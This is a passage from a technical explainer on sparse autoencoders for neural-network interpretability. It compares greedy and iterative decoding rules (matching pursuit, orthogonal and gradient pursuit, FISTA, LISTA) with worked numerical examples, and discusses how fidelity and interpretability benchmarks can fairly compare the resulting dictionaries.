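where the last entry of D₃ is √0.02, rounded, so that D₃ has length 1. The activation is x = (1, 1, 0), the sum of D₁ and D₂. Two atoms are enough for an exact reconstruction.

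The scores for D₁, D₂ and D₃ are 1, 1 and 1.4. D₃ lies close to the direction halfway between D₁ and D₂, so it matches x better than either does, and matching pursuit selects it with a coefficient of 1.4. The residual is then (0.02, 0.02, −0.198), and the new scores are 0.02, 0.02 and 0. The second step selects D₁ (or D₂, since they tie) with a coefficient of 0.02. The squared error after two steps is 0.0396, about 2% of the squared length of x. Selecting D₁ and D₂ would have left no error, but the code represents the activation as almost entirely D₃.

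The theorem's condition fails here because the closest approximation to D₃ is 0.7D₁ + 0.7D₂, whose coefficients add up to 1.4. A greedy rule compares atoms one at a time, so no single step can compare the pair D₁ and D₂ with D₃. As a result, an atom for a common combination can be chosen over the atoms for its parts. *From Flat to Hierarchical* lists the lack of a global optimum among the limitations of MP-SAE.

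TopK with tied weights selects the same two atoms but has a much larger squared error of 1.0, because it gives D₁ a coefficient of 1 in addition to D₃'s 1.4. But the three atoms are again linearly independent, so a TopK autoencoder with untied encoder weights could return exactly the right code and would do better than matching pursuit here. Its encoder vectors would have to be long, about 7 for D₃, and would amplify any noise in the third dimension by the same factor.

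More steps don't necessarily repair the mistake. *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad, 1993) describes a version of matching pursuit that selects the atom whose inner product with the residual is largest in absolute value, so it can take a negative step that lowers an earlier coefficient. In the example, its third step adds D₂ with a coefficient of 0.02, and its fourth lowers the coefficient of D₃ from 1.4 to 1.372. From then on, the residual's length falls by only 2% every three steps, so halving it takes about 100 steps.

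Line 3 of the MP-SAE algorithm, as Costa and colleagues print it, selects the atom with the largest signed inner product rather than the largest absolute value. After the first step, the most recently selected atom always has an inner product of zero (or slightly above zero, if its coefficient was positive and its length is below 1). The maximum therefore can't be negative, so no later step can lower a coefficient. This keeps the code non-negative in nearly all cases, as in a ReLU or TopK autoencoder, but it also prevents the correction. In the example, the third step leaves a residual of (0, 0, −0.198), whose inner products with the atoms are 0, 0 and −0.028. The largest is 0, so the algorithm adds nothing in any later step.

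Costa and colleagues also cite Mallat and Zhang's theorem that, with unlimited steps, the residual shrinks to the part of the activation that no combination of atoms can express. The three atoms here can express every vector in three dimensions, so the residual should shrink to zero, yet under the signed rule its squared length stays at 0.0392. The theorem requires choosing atoms by the absolute value of the inner product, or at least a dictionary in which every nonzero residual has a positive inner product with some atom. A large learned dictionary may well come close to meeting this second condition, in which case the signed rule would rarely get stuck.

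A shrinking residual is not evidence that the selected features are correct. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used synthetic data with known features and found that when the features were made to overlap more, MP-SAE explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well.

### Refitting the earlier coefficients

Matching pursuit sets each coefficient when it selects the atom and changes it only if it selects that atom again. Pati and colleagues illustrate the problem with two overlapping vectors in a plane. The algorithm alternates between them, and each subtraction of one brings back part of the error along the other. If their overlap is 0.8, each step after the first multiplies the length of the residual by 0.8. The residual approaches zero but, except for special inputs, never reaches it.

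Orthogonal matching pursuit is an alternative that selects atoms in the same way but, after every selection, refits the coefficients of all the selected atoms to x − b by least squares. The residual is then orthogonal to every selected atom, not only the latest. The algorithm therefore never selects an atom twice, and it reaches the best reconstruction the dictionary allows in at most as many steps as there are atoms. In two dimensions, it takes at most two steps.

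Refitting takes more computation per step, but whether it takes more overall depends on the signal and the dictionary. Pati and colleagues compared orthogonal matching pursuit with ordinary matching pursuit on a dictionary of 351 wavelets, which are short localised waves. For one signal, orthogonal matching pursuit needed fewer steps but three to eight times as much computation to reach a given error. For another, an exact combination of three wavelets, it finished in three steps, and ordinary matching pursuit needed about 20 times as much computation.

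Gradient pursuit, which Blumensath and Davies proposed, is a compromise. It also adjusts all the selected coefficients at every step, but it moves them only part of the way towards the least-squares solution:

1. Compute the inner products with the residual and add the atom with the largest absolute value to the selected set.
2. Use the inner products of the selected atoms as the direction d in which to change their coefficients. This is the direction in which the squared error falls fastest, and the previous line has already computed it.
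3. Compute v = Dd, the change that this direction would make to the reconstruction.
4. Multiply d by the best step size, ⟨r, v⟩/‖v‖², add the result to the coefficients, and update the residual.

Gradient pursuit's only extra work compared with matching pursuit is finding the step size. It doesn't need the matrix factorisation that efficient versions of orthogonal matching pursuit store and update separately for each activation. Its residual isn't exactly orthogonal to the selected atoms, so it may select an atom again. Blumensath and Davies allow this on purpose, because a large inner product between the residual and a selected atom means that the coefficients are still far from the least-squares solution. Selecting that atom again lets the algorithm adjust the coefficients further before it adds a new atom.

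On the second example, the three methods leave the following squared errors.

| Steps | Matching pursuit | Gradient pursuit | Orthogonal matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 0.0396 | 0.0392 |
| 3 | 0.0392 | 0.0379 | 0 |

All three methods select D₃ first, so none of them finds the exact two-atom solution in two steps. Refitting corrects the coefficients of the atoms already in the set but can't remove an atom from it. At the third step, orthogonal matching pursuit has all three atoms, and least squares gives D₁ and D₂ coefficients of 1 and D₃ a coefficient of 0, which removes D₃ from the code. With a limit of two atoms, the algorithm stops before it can make this correction.

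Researchers can also use these algorithms on a dictionary that was trained with a different rule. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, on frozen dictionaries, orthogonal matching pursuit gave 15 to 25% lower reconstruction error than the dictionaries' own trained encoders.

### Training through the steps

An MP-SAE uses matching pursuit during training as well as afterwards. Its encoder is the loop unrolled, meaning written out as T identical layers that share the matrix D. The selection in line 3 gives no gradient, because a tiny change to the dictionary usually doesn't change which atom is selected. With the selections held fixed, the rest of the loop is multiplications and subtractions, so backpropagation can run through all the steps.

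The atoms then receive slightly different gradients from those in the basic account of the first section, where atom i moved in proportion to zᵢ times the residual. Suppose that an MP-SAE takes two steps, selecting D₁ and then D₂, both of length 1. Gradient descent on the squared error moves D₂ in the direction a₂r₂, which agrees with the basic account. It moves D₁ in the direction

a₁r₂ + ⟨D₁, r₂⟩r₀.

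The second term arises because changing D₁ also changes its coefficient a₁, and therefore the residual left for the second step. The term vanishes if the final residual is orthogonal to D₁, because a small change to a₁ then wouldn't reduce the error.

In the failed example, if the MP-SAE took just one step on x = (1, 1, 0), training would move only D₃, in the direction of the residual (0.02, 0.02, −0.198). This would remove D₃'s small third entry and turn it towards x. If D₁ and D₂ were often active together with similar strength, training would reinforce the greedy mistake and produce an atom for the pair.

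MP-SAE ties its weights by scoring the atoms with D itself instead of a separate encoder matrix, which roughly halves the number of parameters. Costa and colleagues trained several kinds of autoencoder with 1,000 atoms on images of handwritten digits, and MP-SAE still reconstructed the images better than the one-pass autoencoders at every sparsity level they tried. Noroozi and colleagues point out that in an ordinary TopK autoencoder, a long encoder vector or a large bias can lift a latent into the top k regardless of how well its direction fits the activation. Tying the weights removes both effects when the atoms have length 1, so MP-SAE selects atoms only by how well they fit.

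### Repeated atoms and stopping rules

After T steps of matching pursuit, the code has at most T nonzero coefficients, and fewer if the algorithm selects an atom more than once. *Blended Matching Pursuit* (2019) notes that matching pursuit can select an earlier atom again, or a redundant one, which makes the result less sparse than it could be for a given error. When MP-SAE selects an atom twice, it adds the two contributions to a single coefficient, so the second step improves the reconstruction without adding a latent.

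With atoms of length 1, the algorithm usually can't select the same atom twice in a row, because subtracting the atom makes its inner product with the residual zero. It can select the atom again after subtracting others. If MP-SAE selects D₁ and then D₂, the inner product of D₁ with the residual becomes −a₂⟨D₁, D₂⟩. Under the signed rule, D₁ can be selected again only if this value is positive, which requires ⟨D₁, D₂⟩ to be negative. Selecting by absolute value also allows D₁ to return when ⟨D₁, D₂⟩ is positive.

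The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of steps. Like the k in TopK, it sets the same limit on the number of latents for every activation. The alternative is to continue until the residual is shorter than a threshold, which lets the number of latents vary between activations. *From Flat to Hierarchical* uses a threshold of 0.05 in its synthetic experiments, where each input has only one or two active features.

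A threshold needs a second stopping condition, because the residual may never become that short. The dictionary may be unable to express part of the activation, or the signed rule may stop shortening the residual. In the failed example, the residual stays at a length of 0.198, nearly four times the threshold, so a loop with only the threshold would run forever. The method in *From Flat to Hierarchical* therefore also stops when the set of selected atoms no longer changes. The threshold is an absolute length, so an activation that is twice as long will tend to need more steps even if it contains the same features in the same proportions.

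Users can also change the number of steps after training. Each extra step lowers the error or leaves it the same, so running a trained MP-SAE for longer can give a more detailed code. TopK has no such guarantee. Costa and colleagues varied the number of active latents in autoencoders trained on activations from DINOv2, an image model. MP-SAE's error kept falling as the number rose, but TopK autoencoders often got worse when k went far beyond its training value. They suggest that a TopK dictionary becomes specialised for sums of exactly k atoms.

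*From Flat to Hierarchical* ran a related test on a small language model trained on children's stories. It encoded each activation with a code of up to the required size and kept only the k largest coefficients. Late in training, MP-SAE's error again fell steadily as k increased, even past the training value of 100, but at earlier checkpoints it levelled off, as it did for ReLU autoencoders. Mathematically, an extra step is guaranteed only not to increase the error, and how much it helps depends on the dictionary.

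### The cost per step

Every step of matching pursuit multiplies the residual by the whole dictionary, which is as much work as the entire encoder of a one-pass autoencoder. With 512 dimensions and 4,096 atoms, each step takes about 2.1 million scalar multiplications, so a code with ten steps takes about 21 million. The steps also have to run in sequence, since each needs the residual from the one before. Graphics processors can encode many activations in parallel, but they can't run the steps for a single activation in parallel, so training on language-model activations takes many times longer. With a residual threshold, a batch also isn't finished until the activation that needs the most steps is done.

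Blumensath and Davies describe a way to avoid the full multiplication by updating the old scores directly. When the algorithm subtracts aₜDⱼ, the score of each atom Dᵢ changes by −aₜ⟨Dᵢ, Dⱼ⟩, so the algorithm can compute the new scores from the old ones and a table of the inner products between all pairs of atoms. They recommend this when the inner products are easy to store or compute and most of them are zero, as in some hand-designed dictionaries of waveforms. A learned dictionary of 4,096 atoms has about 8.4 million pairs, few of them exactly orthogonal, and the table goes out of date whenever a training update changes the atoms.

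## How can two dictionaries be compared fairly?

Matching pursuit needs many times more computation per activation than TopK, so it's only worth using if it gives a better dictionary. A better dictionary might reconstruct the original activations more closely (fidelity), or have latents that correspond to properties people can recognise and use (interpretability). Researchers can measure fidelity directly, but for interpretability they rely mostly on indirect tests, some of which are unreliable.

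### Fidelity

The usual measure of fidelity is R², the share of variance explained. If x̂ is the reconstruction Dz + b, x̄ is the mean activation and E is the average over activations, then

R² = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖².

R² is 1 for a perfect autoencoder and 0 for one that always returns the mean. Some papers instead report the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 1 − R². If the denominator doesn't subtract the mean from the activations, an autoencoder that always returns the mean can score well. Suppose the mean has length 10 and the activations lie at an average squared distance of 25 from it. This autoencoder's error is 25, and the average squared length of the activations is 125, so it would score 1 − 25/125 = 0.8.

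R² gives equal weight to all errors of the same length, but a network may be much more sensitive to some errors than to others. Loss recovered measures the effect on the network itself. Researchers replace an activation with its reconstruction, let the language model finish its computation, and record the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model predicts the next token badly. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define the score as

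loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀),

where H_orig is the model's normal loss, H* is the loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is the loss when zeros replace the activation. Suppose these losses are 3, 3.35 and 10. The score is then 0.95, which sounds nearly perfect, but a rise of 0.35 in the loss means that the model gives the correct next token about 30% less probability on (geometric) average. Zeros can do so much damage that even a mediocre reconstruction scores close to 1.

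Both measures usually improve as L0 rises, because the sum can include more atoms. Karvonen and colleagues include principal component analysis as a baseline, which describes the data with as many perpendicular directions as there are dimensions. It reconstructs every activation perfectly, but with nearly every coefficient nonzero. If one dictionary reaches an R² of 0.85 at an L0 of 40 and another reaches 0.88 at an L0 of 80, we can't tell from these figures which is better. L0 must be the measured number of nonzero coefficients, because matching pursuit can select an atom twice and BatchTopK can use fewer latents than its setting allows.

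Karvonen and colleagues recommend training several autoencoders of each type, with L0 values between 20 and 200, and comparing the whole curves. The L0 range affects the comparison. With 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK had the best loss recovered below an L0 of 100, followed by TopK and JumpReLU, with ReLU last. At L0 values between 100 and 500, most of the differences nearly disappeared.

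### Reconstruction of image activations

*From Flat to Hierarchical* compares R² at equal sparsity on final-layer activations from four image models (SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and ViT), with one activation per image patch. Training made 50 passes over ImageNet's 1.3 million training images. For DINOv2, that is about 16.9 billion activations according to the calculation in the paper's appendix, but the main text gives about 25 billion. Each dictionary had 25 times as many atoms as the activations had dimensions.

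MP-SAE had a higher R² than the standard autoencoders at comparable L0 on all four models. This consistency makes the direction of the result credible. But each point on the curves comes from a single trained autoencoder, so small gaps may be due to chance. The methods also used different amounts of computation.

The paper treats the higher R² as indirect evidence that MP-SAE finds features a linear readout would miss. But a more flexible rule can also fit activations better by combining atoms that match no feature, and we can't tell from R² alone which explanation is right.

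### Changing k after training

In the DINOv2 test described in the previous section, raising the number of active latents after training improved matching pursuit at every step, could make TopK worse, and eventually made no difference to ReLU. All three outcomes follow from what happens when a rule adds one more atom. If the residual is r and the rule adds an atom D of length 1 with coefficient s, the squared error changes by

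‖r − sD‖² − ‖r‖² = s² − 2s⟨D, r⟩.

Matching pursuit sets s equal to ⟨D, r⟩, so the change is −s², which is never positive.

TopK computes each atom's coefficient s from the whole activation, without subtracting what other atoms already explain. Adding an atom D with a positive coefficient s therefore lowers the squared error only if ⟨D, r⟩, its inner product with the residual r, is more than half of s. Suppose s is 0.5, but the atoms already selected account for most of what D could add, so ⟨D, r⟩ is only 0.1. Adding D then raises the squared error by 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15. Training with a fixed k doesn't correct such scores, because they are outside the top k.

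A ReLU autoencoder has only as many nonzero coefficients as it has positive scores. If 60 scores are positive, k = 100 gives the same code and the same error as k = 60.

Testing a TopK autoencoder at a k far from its training value puts it at a disadvantage that has little to do with the quality of its atoms. A fair comparison requires training a separate TopK autoencoder for each L0.

### Scores against known features

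Artificial data allow a direct test of whether a dictionary contains the right features. *SynthSAEBench* generates activations from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions. The directions are random vectors that an optimiser has pushed apart, and a feature's largest overlap with any other averages about 0.15. The benchmark arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, where a child can be active only when its parent is and at most one sibling is active at a time. The most common features have a 40% chance of being active on an input, and the rarest have a 0.05% chance. On average, 34 features are active at once. The autoencoders have only 4,096 latents, to imitate the situation in a language model, which probably has more features than any dictionary has latents.

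The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well the atoms match the true directions. It pairs N true features dᵢ with p atoms Dⱼ, one to one, in the way that gives the highest total similarity, and takes the average:

MCC = (1/min(p, N)) Σ |⟨Dⱼ, dᵢ⟩|, summed over the matched pairs.

A high MCC means that most atoms each point along a different true feature. Random atoms would score roughly 0.15 in this setting, so the baseline isn't zero. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 autoencoders of five types on these data, and nearly all had an MCC between 0.56 and 0.79.

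MCC depends only on the atoms, not the codes, so it can be high even if the latents are active at the wrong times. In Bal's toy network, two atoms matched a feature almost perfectly but were never active when it was present. Bal also set each matched latent to zero and measured the ratio of the effect on its own feature to the effect on the others. In the autoencoder with k = 4, cosine similarity predicted the logarithm of this ratio well (a correlation of 0.86 among latents that were active for their feature). The correlation was only 0.47 in the autoencoder with k = 13, which was poorer and so needed checking more.

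Detection F1 tests the codes by treating each latent as a detector for the true feature it matches best. Precision (P) is the share of the latent's activations on which the feature is present, and recall (R) is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent is active. F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R). A latent that is active on all 100 appearances of its feature and on 100 other inputs has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67.

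F1 does not measure the size of the coefficients. It can also be high for a dictionary that contains many copies of a few easy features, so *SynthSAEBench* separately reports how many different features the latents match. F1 also depends on L0, because raising L0 increases recall and reduces precision. MCC often stays high at L0 values where F1 has already fallen, so the two scores can be highest at different settings even when every true feature is known.

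The best autoencoder in *SynthSAEBench* reached an F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression classifiers trained on the same activations with the correct labels reached 0.97 for the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contain information that the autoencoders fail to recover. Failure on this benchmark is more informative than success, because its features are built to be linear directions, while a real network's features may not be.

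### Scores without known features

For language models, researchers use tests based on concepts they can label. Karvonen and colleagues collected eight measures into a suite. Chanin, who worked on both this suite and the synthetic benchmark, later audited the suite's general quality tests. He repeated them on the same autoencoder with different random seeds, tracked their scores during training, and, where possible, compared the scores with MCC and F1 on synthetic data. His synthetic controls included an oracle with 4,096 true directions and perfect codes, which should outscore every trained autoencoder.

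Sparse probing starts from texts labelled for a property, such as their language. It selects the few latents (usually 1 to 16) whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the property. It then trains a logistic regression classifier on those latents and measures its accuracy on new texts. High accuracy with one latent means that latent closely tracks the property.

The classifier learns its own threshold for each latent, so a latent that is often weakly active by mistake can still score well. When the concept was a single feature, Chanin also found that using 16 latents gave accuracies above 0.99 for almost every synthetic autoencoder, even though their MCCs were very different. The correlation between accuracy and MCC was 0.70 with one latent, 0.76 with four and 0.49 with 16. For concepts that combined several features, the correlation was highest with 16 latents,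 so the best number of latents depends on the concept.

RAVEL tests whether changing some latents alters one fact in a model without altering related facts. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, a learned mask determines which latent values to copy from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris". The cause score measures how often the model then places Paris in Japan. The isolation score measures how often other attributes, such as the language spoken in Paris, stay the same. The disentanglement score is the average of the two.

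A high RAVEL score shows that the latents offer selective control, but they may not contain everything the model represents about the attribute, because changing a few important latents can be enough to change the output. The suite covers only cities and Nobel Prize winners, and the mask is trained on 7,000 labelled examples. Since RAVEL needs a real language model, Chanin couldn't check it against known features.

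Spurious correlation removal (SCR) begins with a deliberately biased classifier. For example, a classifier trained to predict profession also learns to use gender if the two always coincide in its training texts. The test sets the latents most associated with gender to zero and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a classifier for each of several classes, removes the latents most important to one class, and compares the damage to that class's classifier with the damage to the others. High scores on these tests are supposed to mean that a small set of latents contains a whole concept and little else.

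Chanin found that neither test reliably measures this. With ten latents removed, the oracle scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. With 500 removed, SCR's correlation with MCC was −0.64, so better dictionaries tended to score worse, possibly because a good dictionary holds the unwanted concept in a few latents and removing hundreds more mostly destroys other information. TPP with ten latents removed had almost no correlation with MCC (−0.03). On Gemma-2-2B, both scores fell during training with 500 latents removed, as if training made the autoencoders worse. Chanin advises against using either test. Some of his evidence comes from one family of synthetic data, and the correlation between SCR and MCC varied widely when he changed the data's settings. The decline during training, however, appeared on a real model.

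Automated ratings test whether a verbal description of a latent predicts when it is active. In the version used by Karvonen and colleagues, a language model reads passages that activate the latent and writes a description. A judge model uses this description to predict which of 14 other passages will activate it. Four of the 14 are known to activate the latent and ten are random. If none of the random passages activates it, a judge that always answers "no" is right 71% of the time, so a score of 0.84 is only about 0.13 above that baseline. A broad but dull latent, such as one for commas, can also get a high rating, and the rating doesn't measure which features the dictionary lacks.

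Human raters can also judge whether a latent's examples share a meaning. Human ratings cost more, and raters may favour a method if they know which one produced the examples, so blind rating is preferable. Karvonen and colleagues cite a finding by Paulo and colleagues that automated and human judgements correlate. However, Chanin cites Korznikov and colleagues, who found that random-feature baselines matched trained autoencoders on automated ratings, sparse probing and causal editing. A comparison should therefore include a random baseline.

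Chanin ran each test five times on one fixed autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B. The last column of the table gives the smallest difference between scores from two single runs that is unlikely to be due to the test's randomness (at the 95% level).

| Test | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
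| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Automated rating | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

### Keeping everything else equal

Even a reliable test can't isolate the effect of the decoding rule if the autoencoders differ in other ways, such as width. A wider dictionary can look better or worse depending on the test. When Karvonen and colleagues increased the number of latents from 4,000 to 65,000, the loss-recovered score and automated ratings generally improved, but SCR and the absorption score got worse for most types of autoencoder.

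Two dictionaries may have been trained on very different amounts of data. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) presents BeFOND, an iterative method in which overlapping features compete to explain each input. With 524,000 latents, it matched published JumpReLU autoencoders on sparse probing after training on about 6 million tokens, compared with their 8 billion. BeFOND had no advantage in the amount of data, but it differs in how it learns its dictionary as well as in how it decodes, so the result doesn't show how much the decoding rule contributed. Any saving in computation would also be smaller than the thousandfold saving in tokens, because an iterative method does more work per token.

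Preprocessing matters because L1 shrinkage and MP-SAE's residual threshold are absolute amounts, so their effects depend on the scale of the activations. Karvonen and colleagues rescale activations to an average squared length of 1 during training. In all their tests, they also exclude the special tokens that mark the start, end or padding of a text, because some published autoencoders were not trained on them.

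Two autoencoders usually can't be matched on both training data and computation when one uses an iterative rule. With the same number of tokens, an MP-SAE with 40 steps uses far more computation than a TopK autoencoder, which could use the same budget to train for longer or with more latents. A study has to report both comparisons to show which method learns more from the same data and which gives the better dictionary for the same computation.

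Random variation in training can also determine which dictionary scores best. Chanin trained four similar variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder with three random seeds each. The variants differed by more than chance would explain on only seven of 34 scores, and four of those seven measured fidelity. On several others, including SCR with ten latents removed, a different variant scored best with each seed.

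### The same dictionaries in a different order

The main comparison in *SynthSAEBench* controls for width, training data and L0. It covers L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and MP-SAE autoencoders. Each has 4,096 latents and was trained on 200 million activations. L0 ranges from 15 to 45, with five seeds per setting. MP-SAE had the highest R² but poor MCC and F1. Matryoshka had a poor R² but the best MCC and F1, except at low L0, where many of its latents were dead.

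In *SynthSAEBench*, more overlap between features raised MP-SAE's R² but worsened its feature recovery, while the R² of the one-pass autoencoders fell. The benchmark increased the overlap by reducing the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, at an L0 of 25. Accidental matches between atoms and the residual could explain MP-SAE's gain. By a rough calculation, the best of 4,096 random atoms accounts for about 1.7% of the squared length of a random residual in 768 dimensions and about 5% in 256, without matching any feature. MP-SAE searches for the best atom again at every step, so it has many chances to exploit such matches. Its higher R² on image activations could partly have the same cause, although nobody can test this directly without knowing the true features.

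Matryoshka shows a similar reversal on Gemma-2-2B. Karvonen and colleagues found that it had lower loss recovered than TopK and BatchTopK but the best results on absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP at typical L0 values. Chanin's audit casts doubt on SCR and TPP, but Matryoshka still did best on the other three. The tests agree less when the autoencoders are more alike. In Chanin's audit, the average rank correlation between tests was 0.44 across four very different autoencoders but 0.08 across the four Matryoshka variants, so the choice of test largely determined which variant ranked highest.

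## When recovery fails, is the decoding rule or the dictionary at fault?

A latent can give the wrong value for a feature because its atom points in the wrong direction, or because the decoding rule computes the wrong coefficient for a correct atom. Scores such as detection F1 don't distinguish between these causes. The usual test is to freeze a trained dictionary, replace only the decoding rule, and see whether the codes improve.

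An amortised rule is a single function, learned in training and reused for every later input. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines a sparse autoencoder in these terms. The encoder approximates a search for the best sparse code and may return a different code from the one an exact search would select. The amortisation gap is the loss in quality from using the encoder's code instead of the exact search's code with the same dictionary.

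### Why one pass can't always be exact

O'Neill and colleagues prove that an encoder made of one linear map followed by a ReLU can't recover every sparse code, even when a per-input solver can. They assume that each activation is an exact sum of at most k of p features, that k is at least 2, and that any such combination may occur. They also assume that the activations have m dimensions, which is fewer than p but enough for the solver to recover every code.

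This outline of the proof omits biases. Suppose the dictionary contains the true directions, and let gᵢⱼ = ⟨wᵢ, Dⱼ⟩ be the score of latent i when feature j is active alone with strength 1.

1. When only feature i is active, latent i must return 1, so gᵢᵢ = 1.
2. When features i and j are both active with strength 1, the score of latent i is gᵢᵢ + gᵢⱼ, because scores are linear. It must still be 1, so gᵢⱼ = 0.
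3. The same holds for every pair, so the table of all scores is the p × p identity matrix, which has rank p.
4. But this table is the product WᵀD, which passes through only m dimensions, so its rank is at most m. Since m < p, this is a contradiction.

A small example is a dictionary of three unit vectors, D₁, D₂ and D₃, in a plane at 120° to one another. If at most two of them are active, with positive strengths, every activation has exactly one valid code. With tied weights, the activation D₁ produces scores of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU returns the right code. The activation D₁ + D₂ produces 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so ReLU selects the right atoms at half their strength. Doubling the encoder weights would correct the code for D₁ + D₂ but give D₁ alone a coefficient of 2 instead of 1.

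In this example, the one-pass rule selects the right atoms but assigns them the wrong coefficients. The proof depends on exact coefficients, so it also covers TopK and JumpReLU, which output the selected scores unchanged. It doesn't cover a rule that selects atoms in one pass and then refits their coefficients by least squares.

The theorem is also a worst-case result. It requires exact recovery of every allowed code and does not show how large the gap is on typical data. O'Neill and colleagues point out that earlier work found that one-pass encoders succeed with high probability when the codes are random and the weights start close to the true dictionary. The theorem also does not apply to encoders with several layers or repeated steps.

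O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on data generated from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. They gave each method the true dictionary and scored the method's coefficients using a version of MCC that correlates them with the true feature values instead of comparing directions. An encoder with one hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the one-pass encoder. Solving for each input's coefficients separately, starting from the one-pass code, scored highest.

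### FISTA and LISTA

Most per-input solvers in this literature minimise

½‖x − b − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

the squared error plus an L1 penalty, for a fixed dictionary. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck in a local minimum. The basic method, ISTA, starts from z = 0 and repeats three operations:

1. Compute the residual r = x − b − Dz.
2. Add ηDᵀr to the code, where η is a step size. This raises the coefficients of atoms that match the residual and lowers those of atoms that point against it.
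3. Move every coefficient towards zero by ηλ, and set it to zero if it would change sign.

FISTA adds momentum by taking each gradient step from a point slightly beyond the current code, in the direction of the last change. After t steps, the gap between the objective and its minimum is at most proportional to 1/t².

If coefficients can't be negative, the first ISTA step is a one-pass ReLU encoder with tied weights, and the later steps correct for overlap between dictionary vectors. Take the three vectors at 120°, with λ = 0.03 and η = 2/3. For the input D₁ + D₂, both active coefficients are 0.31, 0.52 and 0.66 after the first three steps and converge to 0.94. For D₁ alone, the active coefficient converges to 0.97. The same procedure therefore works for both inputs, with coefficients slightly below 1 because of L1 shrinkage.

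LISTA, which Gregor and LeCun proposed in 2010, turns a fixed number of these steps into the layers of a neural network. Each layer computes

z ← threshold(Az + Bx),

with its own learned matrices A and B and its own learned thresholds. ISTA is the special case in which A = I − ηDᵀD and B = ηDᵀ in every layer. LISTA can match FISTA's solution in 10 to 20 layers, where FISTA needs more than 100 steps. It is still amortised, because its weights are fitted to the training inputs. It is also large, since for 4,096 latents each A has 16.8 million entries.

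Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, compare these methods with matching pursuit.

| | FISTA | LISTA | Matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | minimum of error plus L1 penalty | fast approximation to the same minimum | low error with few atoms, chosen greedily |
| Coefficients changed per step | all | all | one |
| Can a selected atom leave the code? | yes | yes | no |
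| Typical number of steps | 100–300 | 10–20 | one per active atom |
| Learned weights besides the dictionary | none | new ones in each layer | none |

Suppose x = 2D₁ + D₂ and the two atoms have an inner product of 0.5. Matching pursuit selects D₁ with a coefficient of 2.5, which includes part of D₂'s contribution, and then gives D₂ only 0.75. FISTA adjusts both coefficients together and, with λ = 0.1, converges to 1.93 and 0.93.

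However, joint adjustment doesn't remove the preference for merged atoms, because FISTA minimizes an objective whose minimum isn't always the true code. In the earlier example where matching pursuit failed, x was D₁ + D₂ and a third atom lay almost halfway between them. FISTA with λ = 0.01 gives D₁ and D₂ coefficients of 0.85 each and the third atom 0.2. Once λ exceeds 0.067, only the third atom remains, because one coefficient of about 1.3 incurs a smaller penalty than two coefficients of 1.

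With 512 dimensions and 4,096 atoms, each step of iterative decoding multiplies by the dictionary twice, so 100 steps take about 420 million multiplications, 200 times as many as a one-pass encoder.

### Early swaps on frozen dictionaries

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether shrinkage explains why gated autoencoders reconstruct activations better than ReLU ones. They froze all the directions of a ReLU autoencoder trained on a one-layer language model and learned only a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but only a small part of the difference in reconstruction. They concluded that the gated autoencoder had also learned better encoder and dictionary directions. To compare the dictionaries alone, they replaced both encoders with gradient pursuit, the greedy method that adjusts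 all the selected coefficients at every step.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) applied the same swap to a much larger model, the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. The dictionaries, for layer 20 and with an L0 of about 60, came from Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2 models. For each activation, gradient pursuit could use exactly as many atoms as the encoder had used. The swap reduced the fraction of variance unexplained by 3 to 5%.

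To find which part of the error had shrunk, Engels and colleagues then fitted a linear map that predicts the autoencoder's error from the activation, and called the remainder the nonlinear error. If an autoencoder returned 90% of every activation, for example, the error would be 10% of the activation, and a linear map could predict all of it. Gradient pursuit left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, and Engels and colleagues suggest that it mainly corrected easy errors such as shrinkage (the reconstructions in Gemma Scope are about 10% too short on average).

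The nonlinear error probably does not consist of features that the dictionary has yet to learn. At a fixed L0, this error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as the dictionaries grew. Engels and colleagues also trained new autoencoders on each part of the error. The one trained on the nonlinear part left more variance unexplained than the one trained on the linear part (59% against 54%), and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on automated ratings.

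These results suggest that the encoders of good published autoencoders account for little of the reconstruction error. But gradient pursuit is greedy, so a better solver might improve reconstruction more, as orthogonal matching pursuit did on the dictionaries in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*. Testing whether the new codes identify the model's features more accurately requires data with known features, because reconstruction error doesn't measure this.

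### How many dimensions recovery needs

Barin-Pacela and colleagues begin with two bounds on the number of dimensions m needed to recover k active features out of p. A nonlinear solver needs a number of the order of

k ln(p/k),

provided that the feature directions are suitably random. A linear readout that tolerates a fixed small error needs at least the order of

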